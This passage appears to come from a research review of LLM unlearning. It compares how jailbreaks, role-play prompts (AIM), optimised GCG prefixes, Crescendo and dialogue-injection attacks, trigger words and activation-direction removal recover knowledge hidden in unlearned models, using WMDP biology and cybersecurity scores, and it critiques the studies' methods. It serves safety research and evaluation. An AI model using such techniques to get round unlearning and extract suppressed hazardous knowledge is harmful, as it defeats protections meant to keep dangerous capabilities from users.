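They scored each reply from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained. In the main experiments, they unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The table shows the versions in which they updated all the weights, plus one in which they only prompted the model to behave as if it had never known the person. For DPO, the preferred text was an invented biography. Rejection tuning trains the model to say that it does not know the answer.

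| Method | Llama-3-8B, plain | Llama-3-8B, adversarial | Rise | Phi-3-mini, plain | Phi-3-mini, adversarial | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 47.4 | 55.8 | 8.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 12.0 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 10.4 |
| DPO | 38.5 | 41.6 | 3.1 | 19.1 | 29.9 | 10.8 |
| Rejection tuning | 13.4 | 22.8 | 9.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 8.8 |
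| Instruction to forget | 1.9 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 34.6 | 32.2 | −2.4 |

The Phi-3 results show why the original model has to be tested on the same questions. NPO's score rose by 10.4 points, but the original model's rose by 8.4, because the adversarial questions were easier for Phi-3. The two sets of questions were about equally easy for Llama-3-8B, probably because Jin and colleagues had kept only questions that it could answer. The rises for Llama-3 are therefore better evidence that the attack worked. The largest was 15.1 points, for gradient ascent, compared with 1.3 for the original model.

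However, GPT-4 wrote the adversarial questions separately rather than rewording the original ones, so some of the rise may come from asking about different facts. Several of the nine kinds of question also supply information. Multiple-choice questions, for example, include the right answer, so a reply that merely repeated all the options would score well on shared wording.

Some of the questions are about someone other than the person to be forgotten. The published examples for Stephen King include a reverse question about who wrote *Lord of the Flies* (William Golding), described in the question as an early influence on King. A model that had forgotten King but still knew Golding would have met the benchmark's goal, yet its correct answer would count as a leak.

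This flaw could explain part of the large rise for gradient ascent, which left much of the model's knowledge of related people and works intact. On plain questions about these neighbouring subjects, the model scored 73.6 after gradient ascent, compared with 85.3 originally and 45.6 after rejection tuning. But the flaw cannot be the whole explanation, because the model scored 69.9 on the same questions after NPO, yet its score on the adversarial ones rose by only 3.8 points.

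Jin and colleagues report that the most effective kinds of prompt were the added command, the affirmative opening, multiple choice and the reverse question. Role-play was not among them, but their version of it was rather mild. In the published example, the user plays a keen reader of horror fiction who wants to know which book made King famous. Giving the model an elaborate role might have worked better.

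The rejection-tuned Llama-3 model supports the argument about refusals more directly. Jin and colleagues also took sentences from each person's Wikipedia page, removed a word or phrase, and asked the models to fill in the blank. The original model scored 85.9 on this task. The rejection-tuned model scored 72.7, compared with only 13.4 on plain questions. Rejection tuning had trained the model to decline questions about a person, and filling in a blank was different enough from answering a question to bring most of the facts back. The change of task made much less difference for gradient ascent, which scored 39.1 on the blanks, and NPO, which scored 33.4.

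The nine kinds of adversarial prompt fit the argument less well. They recovered more information from the model trained with gradient ascent than from the rejection-tuned model, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument. Most of them are still recognisable as questions about the person, which may be why the rejection-tuned model kept declining them.

### Prompts that leave out the name

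If suppression depends on a prompt's subject matter, removing the words that identify the subject should weaken it more than changing the speaker does. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence on this, and includes the original model's results on the same prompts. Its method, ERUF, looks for a direction in the model's activations associated with a particular person and weakens the activations along it. ERUF then trains small added matrices to reproduce the resulting behaviour, using DPO and a penalty on the person's name.

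They tested Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning 11 well-known people. Some prompts gave the person's name, and others gave a nickname, clues such as song titles, or only a general description. Their "instruction pressure" prompts also used indirect cues, and told the model to answer factually and avoid generic replies. These prompts come closest to Wang and colleagues' instruction override. The table shows how often the reply named the person or used a known alias.

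| Prompt | Original model | ERUF | ERUF as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 61.4% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Nickname | 57.8% | 7.9% | 14% |
| Clues | 37.9% | 9.1% | 24% |
| Description | 18.8% | 9.7% | 52% |
| Instruction pressure | 42.2% | 24.9% | 59% |

ERUF's effect was weaker when the prompt contained less of the person's name. When the prompt gave the full name, the unlearned model almost never named the person in its reply. When the prompt gave only a description, the unlearned model named the person about half as often as the original model did. This is consistent with the name itself triggering most of the suppression. Wang and colleagues' rewrites, by contrast, kept every technical term in the question.

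Instruction pressure raised the rate at which the ERUF model named the person from 9.7% with a description to 24.9%. It had a similar effect on the original model, so ERUF's share rose only from 52% to 59%. Without the original model's results, the whole increase in ERUF's rate would have looked like recovered knowledge.

Mahmood and colleagues also use a broader measure, which counts a fact as recovered if the reply names the person, if it contains at least 15% of a list of related keywords, or if the model assigns enough probability to words associated with the person. By this measure, the original model scored 69.7% on both the descriptions and the pressure prompts, while ERUF scored 21.3% on the descriptions and 34.1% on the pressure prompts. This suggests that the pressure had a real effect, of about 13 points. However, the measure is deliberately permissive, and a reply could pass by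 repeating keywords from the clues in the prompt.

The prompts also differ in more than wording, since a request for a public profile and a quiz clue call for different replies. ERUF is also the team's own method, although the most relevant figures here are unfavourable to it. The team acknowledges that recovery under instruction pressure is one of the method's remaining weaknesses.

### A role-play test in which gibberish counts as forgetting

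In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak that casts the model as an adviser without moral limits. They used it on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had unlearned private details about invented people, such as postal addresses. One version used their own method, ReLearn, which rewrites each question in several ways and trains the model to give relevant but vague answers. The others used gradient ascent and NPO, both with added training on the retain set.

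Xu and colleagues mainly measure the share of questions whose answers the model has forgotten. The role-play prompt lowered this share by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO, but raised it by 6.9% for ReLearn. They conclude that ReLearn resists jailbreaks and that the other two methods weaken the model's resistance to them.

Comparing the levels gives a different result from comparing the changes. In the main results, without role-play, the share was 100% for gradient ascent, 99% for NPO and 88% for ReLearn. If the role-play test started from these values, it ended at about 95% for gradient ascent, 90% for NPO and 94% or 95% for ReLearn. On this measure, ReLearn was no better than gradient ascent, even with the jailbreak.

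The measure can score a broken model as successfully unlearned. It counts an answer as forgotten if the reply contradicts the correct answer or contains too few of the key names and details, and gibberish contains too few. GPT-4o rated the fluency of replies from the gradient ascent and NPO models at barely above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, while ReLearn's scored 4.9. The gradient ascent and NPO models had therefore "forgotten" nearly everything partly because they could no longer write sentences. Makovska and Fletcher (2026) argue in *Between Suppression and Collapse* that refusals, empty replies and repetitive loops should not count as successful unlearning, and that a model should still be able to answer the prompt.

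ReLearn's improvement may also have little to do with unlearning. Llama-2-7B-Chat had been through safety training before unlearning, and AIM is a familiar jailbreak that such a model may well refuse. A refusal contains no private details, so the measure would count it as forgetting. Xu and colleagues say that ReLearn maintains and even strengthens the base model's resistance to jailbreaks. The role-play prompt may therefore have made the model refuse more often, and the extra forgetting would then come from its safety training.

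## Five unlearning methods under one set of prompts: the WMDP++ study

The studies of reframed questions used different models, questions and scoring, which makes it hard to compare unlearning methods across them. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya tested five methods with the same prompts on two models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Their benchmark, WMDP++, keeps the WMDP questions and adds attacks on the unlearned models and safe questions on neighbouring subjects.

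Four of the methods are RMU, ELM, NPO and SimNPO. The fifth is OrthoGrad, which Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues introduced in *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025). Suppose the update that weakens a model's grasp of a forbidden article would also weaken its grasp of an article about beekeeping. OrthoGrad removes the part of the update that affects the beekeeping article. At each step it takes a small sample of retain texts and computes

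$$g_u^{\perp}=g_u-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\langle g_u,q_i\rangle\,q_i$$

Here $g_u$ is the gradient for a sample of forget-set texts, and $q_1,\dots,q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of the $k$ retain texts. A small enough step along $g_u^{\perp}$ leaves the model's loss on those texts almost unchanged. Fetaya helped develop OrthoGrad, but the method does not do well in the new results.

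Diamant and colleagues used published weights for both ELM models and for the Zephyr versions of RMU, NPO and SimNPO. They trained the other models, looking for settings that lowered the WMDP score sharply without lowering the MMLU score much.

They then tried three attacks. The first was an optimised prefix from enhanced GCG, the search that brings an unlearned model's internal states closer to the original's. The second, Crescendo, leads up to the question gradually over several turns of conversation. The third, DIA (Dialogue Injection Attack), puts an invented conversation before the question, in which the model appears to agree to comply. The team dropped another attack because its machine-written prefixes leaked hints. In a separate test, they placed solved questions before the real one.

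### Similar scores before the attacks, different ones after

The table gives the biology results. "Best attack" is the highest score under any of the three attacks, and the recovery shares are calculated from the published accuracies. The boundary questions are the safe questions on neighbouring subjects.

| Model | Method | Plain | Best attack | Recovery share | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
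| Llama-3-8B | Original | 69.1% | Not reported | | 60.1% | 100% |
| | RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 7% | 40.2% | 26% |
| | ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 44% | 53.9% | 48% |
| | NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 62% | 49.0% | 36% |
| | SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 79% | 37.1% | 29% |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 84% | 53.8% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.9% | Not reported | | 58.7% | 98% |
| | RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 14% | 57.6% | 47% |
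| | ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 70% | 52.8% | 28% |
| | NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 65% | 42.3% | 26% |
| | SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | −21% | 47.4% | 67% |
| | OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 47% | 52.7% | 36% |

On plain questions, the RMU version of Llama-3 got 318 of the 1,273 right and the SimNPO version 332, a difference well within chance. Under the best attack, RMU got 358 right and SimNPO 765. OrthoGrad also looked successful on plain questions, at 27.4%, but the prefix brought it to within seven points of the original model. ELM had the highest plain score of the five Llama-3 models, so it would have ranked last on plain accuracy alone, but it ranked second under attack.

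The Llama-3 model unlearned with SimNPO scored only 37.1% on MMLU, yet with a prefix it answered 60.1% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. It could not have done this if unlearning had destroyed its ability to answer questions. At least on biology, much of the apparent damage was probably a failure to use knowledge still stored in the weights. Running the same prefix on MMLU would show whether the general ability comes back too.

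SimNPO on Zephyr has a negative share because it still answered 45.6% of the plain questions correctly and every attack lowered that score. The best-attack score, which Diamant and colleagues present as a worst case, leaves out the plain question, although that was the most effective prompt for this model. It also leaves out the solved questions, one set of which raised ELM on Zephyr to 55.8%, above its listed worst case of 54.1%.

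In cybersecurity the original models scored only 44.4% and 41.8%, so there was less to recover. On Llama-3, the best attack recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy for NPO and SimNPO and almost three quarters for OrthoGrad. The figures for SimNPO and OrthoGrad are the most reliable, since each model got more than 200 extra questions right. NPO had lost only eight points, so its share is much less certain. On Zephyr, the best attack recovered between 45% and 57% of the loss for ELM, NPO and OrthoGrad. For RMU, the attacks recovered nothing on Llama-3 and 1.4 points on Zephyr, which could be chance.

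All these scores come from the probabilities of the answer letters. Feng and colleagues attacked unlearned models by training them further, and found that accuracy returned to its original level when they ranked the answer letters but not when they ranked the wording of the options. A model that picks the right letter again may therefore not give the same answer in its own words.

### Whether RMU held out or broke down

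On Llama-3, RMU has the lowest scores under attack, and Diamant and colleagues describe it as significantly more robust than the other methods. But it also cut the biology version's MMLU score by a third, from 60.1% to 40.2%. The cybersecurity version scored 23.0% on MMLU, slightly below chance. That model could no longer answer questions on history or law either, so its failure on cybersecurity questions isn't evidence that RMU removed cybersecurity knowledge in particular.

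Its scores barely changed with the prompt. It got 26.57% on plain questions and under both dialogue attacks, and 26.47% with the optimised prefix, a difference of two questions out of 1,987. A model that gives the same answers whatever comes before the question looks very robust on a worst-case measure.

RMU seems hard to tune on Llama-3-8B. Gandikota and colleagues searched over several settings when they trained their own version, but its MMLU score also dropped to about 40%, from 62.1%. Jang and colleagues tested filler text on an RMU version of the related Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had kept more of its general ability, so damage on this scale may be avoidable.

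The published RMU version of Zephyr is a fairer test, because its MMLU score is only a point below the original's. The prefix raised its biology score from 31.7% to 36.4%, or about 60 more right answers, and neither dialogue attack raised it. Of the Zephyr models that had unlearned most of the biology, this one regained the least. However, Łucki and colleagues had already brought the same published weights to 53.9% with the same kind of prefix, so the 36.4% from this one search cannot be taken as a limit on what the model knows.

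RMU also damaged Zephyr in ways that MMLU does not detect. To test for this, Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 draw 25 topics from each of the two WMDP subjects and write four safe, expert-level questions on each topic. The original Zephyr answered 98 of the 100 biology questions correctly, and the RMU version answered 47. Early results from Li and colleagues had suggested the same problem. In their test, unlearning lowered Zephyr's score on virology, an MMLU subject, from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its college biology score fell by less than a point and its overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points.

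The boundary questions also have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The prompt asked for PhD-level questions, yet the original Llama-3 got every biology question right and Zephyr missed two. On school and college biology from MMLU, the same models scored only 75% and 72%. The supposedly harder questions must have been easier, perhaps because the wording of the options gave the answers away. A fall from 98% to 47% on such questions is still large, but it may reflect trouble answering anything that mentions viruses more than a loss of expert knowledge.

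### Scores that repeat to the exact question

The solved questions raised scores only for the ELM models. For the other four methods, WMDP biology scores stayed in or fell to a range of about 24% to 29%, which Diamant and colleagues interpreted as a failure to recover knowledge.

Some of these models had scored higher without the solved questions. Adding them lowered SimNPO on Zephyr from 45.6% to about 27% on WMDP biology, and from 67% to 25% on the boundary questions. RMU on Zephyr fell from 47% to 25% or 26% on the boundary questions. Because the added text stopped these models from giving correct answers they had given without it, this prompt cannot be used to test whether they retain further knowledge.

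For RMU, the likely reason is the vocabulary of the solved questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues tested the Zephyr version in *Position* (2024) and found, as in *BLUR*, that a single forget-set term in a wrong option was enough to disrupt RMU. Its overall MMLU accuracy fell by 28%, while the unedited model's generally rose slightly. Several biology questions in a row could easily do more harm than one term.

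The same scores also recur suspiciously often. The 24.67% (314 right answers) that recurs for RMU and SimNPO on Llama-3 appears seven times in the biology results, and 24.74% (315) appears ten times, across different methods, prompts and base models. A model guessing at random would get any particular number of right answers less than 3% of the time. On the boundary questions, 14 of the 16 results (four methods on two models with two sets of solved questions) are exactly 25 out of 100. Models that always chose the same letter would again produce this pattern.

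This can be checked on MMLU because its answer key is known. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that the right answer is A for 22.9% of the questions, B for 24.7%, C for 25.5% and D for 26.9%. The broken RMU version of Llama-3 scored 23.0%, close to what a model gets by always answering A. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) documents the same thing in a model unrelated to unlearning, which scored 22.97% on MMLU and answered A on 98.6% of the questions.

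*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with several older ones, and some of the models unlearned with the older methods collapsed. Their scores connect the MMLU answer key to WMDP. The RMU model for biology scored 22.95% on MMLU, which fits answering A every time, and 24.67% on WMDP biology, the same figure that recurs in WMDP++. Two models unlearned with gradient ascent and a variant of it both scored 26.89% on MMLU, which fits answering D every time, and 24.04% on WMDP biology, or 306 correct answers.

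If A is the correct answer to 314 of the 1,273 biology questions and D to 306, then B or C is correct for the remaining 653. Two other scores recur in WMDP++, 24.74% (315 questions) and 26.55% (338 questions), and the second appears three times on Zephyr. These also add up to 653 questions, so the four repeated scores would match the shares of questions that have each of the four letters as the correct answer.

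This remains an inference from totals, because Diamant and colleagues do not report which letters their models chose. *Leak@k* (2025) added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the biology questions, and an RMU model chose that option 62.5% of the time and spread its other choices almost evenly over A to D. This result is not evidence against a fixation on one letter, because the test ranked the wording of the options instead of the letters. It also put no solved questions before the test questions.

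The repeated scores weaken another conclusion of the WMDP++ study, that unlearned models are relatively safe from people who cannot inspect the weights. Diamant and colleagues base this on the dialogue attacks, which usually failed where the optimised prefix worked. On Llama-3 biology, SimNPO scored 24.67% under both dialogue attacks and OrthoGrad 24.74% under both. If these models gave the same letter for every question, the attacks had stopped them from answering properly, and the low scores don't show that their knowledge was out of reach. The chat format may have contributed, because Llama-3-8B is a text-completion model and, unlike Zephyr, has had no chat training. The study gives no scores for the original models under the attacks, so it is unclear whether an unedited Llama-3 would have done any better.

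### Why ordinary biology restored more than hazardous biology

ELM on Zephyr is the clear exception, and solved questions helped it more the further they were from the forbidden subject. With the same questions added, the original Zephyr scored between 63.6% and 65.0%. With those scores as the ceiling, ELM's recovery share was 34% after other WMDP questions, 54% after boundary questions and 79% after school and college biology.

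One would expect the reverse order if the added questions worked by supplying relevant facts or reminding the model of the subject. Diamant and colleagues included the hazardous pairs as the extreme case, to represent a user who already has some dangerous knowledge and wants more. For this model, such a user would have done better by adding college textbook material than by adding the hazardous pairs.

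The order fits the explanation from ELM's training, in which harmless context weakens the suppression and forbidden context triggers it. The boundary questions make it possible to test this against another explanation, that examples help more the further they are from the question being asked. The ELM version of Zephyr answered 28% of the boundary questions correctly on their own, 77% after solved WMDP questions and 93% after other solved boundary questions, so the examples most like the question worked best. In both results, examples further from the *forbidden* subject restored more accuracy, as the explanation from ELM's training predicts.

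With the solved questions, this model's boundary score rose from 28% to 93%, close to the original Zephyr's 99% with the same questions. The model had therefore kept almost all of its safe knowledge, and the plain prompt had failed to bring it out. Diamant and colleagues take low boundary scores as evidence that unlearning severely damages safe knowledge, but a low score can also come from the prompt.

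Resemblance to forbidden text cannot fully explain the results, since even the hazardous questions raised the score. Putting any text in front of the question seems to weaken ELM's suppression on Zephyr, while forbidden content seems to cancel part of the gain. Very different kinds of text had similar effects. Crescendo brought the score to 54.1%, and Hindi filler had brought it to between 55% and 57% in tests by Jang and colleagues. DIA reached 45.8% with a fixed conversation that contains no biology, so its 19-point gain must have come from knowledge in the weights. Crescendo's conversation is about the subject and could have supplied some hints.

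The solved questions might also have helped by showing the model how to answer. This seems less likely, judging by the illustration that Diamant and colleagues print. Each solved question there is followed by the text of the right answer, without the four options or a letter, so it doesn't show how to choose a letter. But the three sets of examples differ in length, difficulty and authorship as well as in subject, and any of these could explain part of the difference in their effects.

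The 39.7% score after the hazardous examples is weak evidence of knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, so a model that knew no biology could beat 39.7% by always picking the longest answer. That model would get about 175 fewer questions right than the ELM model did with school and college biology in its prompt.

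Solved questions had much less effect on ELM on Llama-3 than on Zephyr, and both dialogue attacks lowered its score to about 25%. The optimised prefix reached 49.1%, so the model had kept a good deal of knowledge that the other prompts did not bring out. ELM's strong response to preceding text on Zephyr is evidently not due to ELM alone.

All the solved questions in this test were on biology. Questions on history or law, cut to the same length, would be a step further from the forbidden subject. If that distance is what matters, they should restore at least as much as the school biology questions did.

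## Training with random noise, and why reports on the same prefix method disagree

Łucki and colleagues found that the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B answered 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly when given an optimised prefix from enhanced GCG. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports only 36.4% for the same model and method. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report an even lower score for another RMU model in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, which tests a defence that adds random noise during unlearning. Some of the same researchers had written the earlier paper on why ordinary GCG fails against RMU.

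### Forbidden words as triggers

*BLUR* had shown that a single forbidden word can spoil an RMU-trained model's answer to a harmless question. The noise was originally meant to fix this weakness, not to prevent leaked answers.

Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a flaw that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data so that a model misbehaves whenever it reads a certain trigger. In their account, the forget set is the poisoned data, its words are the triggers, and the misbehaviour in RMU is the shift of the activations towards a random vector. The model learns to react to the forbidden words whatever the rest of the text is about, although nobody intends harm and the model gains no new ability.

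The formal version of this account treats every word in the forget set as a trigger, which would include "the", although training on the retain set presumably protects such common words. Triggers appear to vary in strength. When the team inserted two-word phrases from the forget set into MMLU questions, accuracy fell further if the phrase was closer in meaning to the document it came from.

In their main test, they replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with the name of the Covid-19 virus. The original Zephyr scored 58.4% on the ordinary questions and 59.8% on the altered ones, while the RMU version fell from 56.8% to 47.3%. Adaptive RMU, a variant from the group's earlier paper, scales RMU's random target vector to the size of the original model's activations on the same text. The model trained with it fell from 56.7% to 43.3%. In both methods, larger target vectors made the model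 more fragile, as the backdoor account predicts.

One version of NPO did much worse, falling from 55.8% to 29.4%. *BLUR* had found a change of less than a point for NPO in a very similar test, so NPO's fragility probably depends on how a team trains the model.

Another part of the account is that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. The altered MMLU questions show only that a trigger can block harmless knowledge, so they cannot show that forbidden knowledge is hidden rather than erased.

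### How the noise is meant to help

During RMU training, the retain term pulls the activations on harmless text towards their values in the original model. Random noise augmentation (RNA), the team's defence, adds small random numbers to those values at one layer, with new numbers at every training step. Training therefore pulls the activations towards a small region around the original values instead of an exact point. A forbidden word in a harmless question should then stand out less from ordinary variation. In methods such as NPO, the targets are the original model's predictions, and the noise blurs those.

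Dang and colleagues support this with an estimate of the probability that a model trained with noise escapes the harm from a forbidden word:

$$P\approx\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\,\frac{1}{1+r}\right]$$

Here η is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, ν is the variance of the training noise, and r measures how much more sensitive the model's loss is to small changes when the word is present. If η and ν are equal and r is 1, the probability is about 35%. More training noise raises the probability, but never above 50%. The variances in the published proof lead to √(1+r²) in place of 1+r, which would lower the example to about 30%.

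The team's theoretical guarantee for the method is weak. The proof treats the trained model as an ordinary unlearned model with fresh random noise in its activations. This noise has no preferred direction, so it can cancel a disturbance only by chance. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

On the altered MMLU questions, training with noise raised RMU's score from 47.3% to 52.3% and Adaptive RMU's from 43.3% to 56.6%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team tried ten noise levels for each method and reported the best. RMU's gain disappeared when they inserted the most typical phrases from the forget set instead of the virus's name. With two-word phrases, RMU scored 52.7% without noise and 52.1% with noise. Adaptive RMU still gained more than five points in that test.

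General ability changed little. On ordinary MMLU questions, RMU's score rose by 0.1 points and Adaptive RMU's fell by 0.3. On eight other tests, including some of common sense, science and truthfulness, neither changed by more than 1.4 points. Some of the other methods lost slightly more, up to 2.6 points.

But the noise also weakened the unlearning a little. The average score on plain WMDP questions rose from 28.2% to 29.8% for RMU and from 28.6% to 30.0% for Adaptive RMU. Models trained with noise regained forbidden knowledge faster when the team trained them further on forget-set texts. They generally recovered more of it from training on Wikipedia articles too.

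### Prefixes with and without noise

Dang and colleagues ran enhanced GCG on these models once with the biology forget set and once with the cybersecurity forget set. They also tried a recovery method that edits activations. It calculates the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations at each layer, then removes that direction while the model answers. The scores below are for biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.5%.

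| Model | Plain | Prefix from biology data | Prefix from cybersecurity data | Direction removed (biology data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 30.9% | 27.4% | 64.0% |
| RMU with noise | 30.5% | 42.8% | 30.7% | 59.4% |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4% | 43.9% | 41.3% | 64.8% |
| Adaptive RMU with noise | 31.3% | 34.6% | 34.2% | 58.8% |

With the biology data, the prefix recovered much more from RMU when the model had been trained with noise, and much less from Adaptive RMU. It would be odd for the same noise to make one method easier to undo and such a similar method harder to undo. Noise also had opposite effects on two versions of NPO that differ in how they preserve other knowledge, raising the prefix score from 32.2% to 49.7% in one and lowering it from 52.9% to 32.4% in the other.

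Dang and colleagues conclude that training with random noise has no consistent effect on recovery. The results probably vary because the search finds a good string on some runs and not on others. Repeating the search several times on each model would show how much of the difference is due to chance. For now, the fall in Adaptive RMU's score and the rise in RMU's are not good evidence that the noise protects one model or harms the other.

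The one clear positive result in the cybersecurity column is for Adaptive RMU. A prefix found using cybersecurity data raised its biology score by almost 12 points, or about 150 more correct answers. The search used no biology data, so the prefix is very unlikely to have contained hints about the answers.

### Three studies of the same attack

The 27.4% in the table is sometimes a tempting comparison with the other two studies, but it comes from a prefix built on cybersecurity data. The closer equivalent is 30.9%:

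| | Łucki and colleagues | *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU weights | Published | Published | Trained by the team |
| Original model | 64.4% | 65.9% | 64.5% |
| RMU, plain question | 29.9% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| RMU, with prefix | 53.9% | 36.4% | 30.9% |
| Recovery share | 70% | 14% | 8% |

Different weights may explain part of the third result. In that study, RMU and Adaptive RMU scored similarly without the prefix but 13 points apart with it, so small differences in training might matter a lot. However, the first two studies used the same weights, and their prefix scores still differ by 17.5 points (about 223 questions, or roughly nine standard errors).

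Those two studies also got slightly different results on plain questions, by less than two points. The same weights should give the same letter probabilities for identical prompts, apart from tiny rounding effects, so the teams must have formatted or scored the questions differently. Formatting can affect results much more when a prefix is added.

Selecting the best prefix may well explain the rest of the gap. Łucki and colleagues collected 24 prefixes for the RMU model and reported the accuracy of the best one. Accuracy varied widely between prefixes and some stayed below 40%, so 36.4% would not have been unusual for a single prefix from their collection. Dang and colleagues describe no such selection for their prefixes, although they report the best of several settings for another attack.

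The search budgets are harder to compare. Dang and colleagues ran each search for 1,500 steps. Łucki and colleagues give no total, and they repeatedly started the search on a harder question from a prefix found on an easier one. That could have given their searches a large head start even if both teams had stopped after the same number of steps.

The searches may also have had different aims. Łucki and colleagues compared the unlearned model's internal states with the original's and made further changes specifically for RMU. Dang and colleagues describe the attack as making a chosen reply more likely and mention none of these changes. If their description is complete, we would expect the attack to do poorly on RMU, because the model keeps writing nonsense even after the opening of a correct answer. But the same search reached 43.9% on Adaptive RMU, which disrupts activations in much the same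 way, so the difference in aims cannot be the whole explanation.

The choice of questions could matter too. Łucki and colleagues searched on six WMDP questions, while Dang and colleagues name only the forget set they used. Dang and colleagues' noise-trained RMU model scored 30.7% on biology when they searched on cybersecurity data and 42.8% when they searched on biology data. However, they ran a new search for each data set, so some or all of that difference may be luck.

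### The effect of chat markers

One prefix that Łucki and colleagues found scored about 20 points lower without the chat template. That drop is larger than the difference between the two studies' results on the published RMU model. A team that searched in one format and tested in the other could therefore mistake a successful prefix for a failed one.

Results for methods other than prefixes also depend on the template. Łucki and colleagues trained an early version of their refusal model only on prompts with chat markers. It scored 28.7% on biology with the markers but 46.8% without them. When they removed a single main direction from the RMU model's activations, that model scored 53.7% with the markers and 34.1% without them.

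They suggest that language models can keep separate behaviours for separate settings, much as a backdoored model behaves differently when its trigger is present. They therefore applied the template to a random half of the training examples for their final refusal and NPO models.

The template used in the final test cannot by itself explain why the studies disagree, because Łucki and colleagues exceeded 50% both with and without the markers, using a suitable prefix for each format. The result depends on whether the search and the test used the same format. Dang and colleagues tested their models on plain multiple-choice prompts but do not state which format they used in the search. Settling the question would require running the prefixes from all three studies on the published weights in both formats.

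### What a failed search leaves open

The 53.9% result shows that much of the biology knowledge was still in the RMU model's weights. Later failed searches don't change that, because each one shows only that a particular procedure, with its own budget, questions and prompt format, did not find a suitable string.

The third study's own results are evidence of this. The best prefix for RMU reached only 30.9%, but removing a direction from the same model's activations brought the score to 64.0%, almost the original level. The same few directions were removed for every question, so the more than a thousand separate answers could not have come from them. The direction came from a comparison with the original model, but Łucki and colleagues had also found directions using only the RMU model, by comparing its activations on forbidden and harmless text. Removing these brought the score to between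 52.5% and 54.6%.

Łucki and colleagues found a similar contrast with misspelled questions. Inserting stray characters at regular intervals hardly changed the RMU model's score. When they instead used the model's activations to find the words that set off the noise, and altered only those words, its accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions. Someone who tried only the first method might have concluded that misspellings do not work against RMU.

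Łucki and colleagues also gave those altered questions to an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, and its accuracy rose by up to 29%. The search required access to the first model's activations, but the finished questions worked without access to the second model's. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare prompts on a downloadable RMU model and use them on a hosted one.

The variation between searches also makes it risky to rank unlearning methods by a single prefix. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, RMU regained far less on Zephyr biology than ELM did, but with the prefix from Łucki and colleagues, RMU's recovery share matches ELM's 70%. RMU's apparent advantage could therefore come entirely from a weak search against it.

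One alternative is to try many kinds of attack. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Che and colleagues that used ready-made attacks on eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all of them vulnerable to varying degrees. Łucki and colleagues stress that attacks must also be adapted to the method being tested, as they did when they modified GCG.

Attacks on a model's activations could show more quickly how much knowledge is left, but they do not necessarily predict which prompts will work. Dang and colleagues tested nine methods with and without noise, making 18 models. In every model, removing a direction from the activations recovered more biology knowledge than adding a prefix did when both attacks used cybersecurity data. Biology scores ranged from 46.4% to 63.1% with the direction removed and from 27.2% to 49.4% with a prefix.

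The order of the models was much less consistent. For one version of NPO, removing a direction found with biology data gave 61.0% for the model trained without noise and 59.7% for the model trained with it, while the prefix gave 52.9% and 32.4% respectively. The activation attack indicated that both models had kept nearly the same amount of knowledge, but it did not predict that a prefix would recover far more of it from the model trained without noise.

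## Whether a recovered answer is knowledge, a hint or a guess

The best optimised prefix from Łucki and colleagues brought the RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 53.9% on the WMDP biology questions, but the model need not have known all of those answers. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of them and guesses blindly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

An accuracy of 53.9% corresponds to a $k$ of about 39%, which means the model would know about 490 of the 1,273 answers and guess another 196 correctly. Nearly three in ten of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

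Luck of this kind does not distort the recovery share, because converting every accuracy to $k$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The bigger problem is that a model without the knowledge may do better than blind guessing, because the prompt may contain a hint or the wording of the options may point to the right one. The extra right answers would then look like recovered knowledge.

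### Prompts that give the answer away

In a PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) attack, one language model writes a prompt for a target model, and a third model scores the target's reply. If the score is low, the attacking model revises the prompt with its earlier attempts in view. PAIR often succeeds in fewer than 20 attempts. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports trying PAIR to write text that would go before WMDP questions, but leaves it out of the final results because the text kept helping with the answers.

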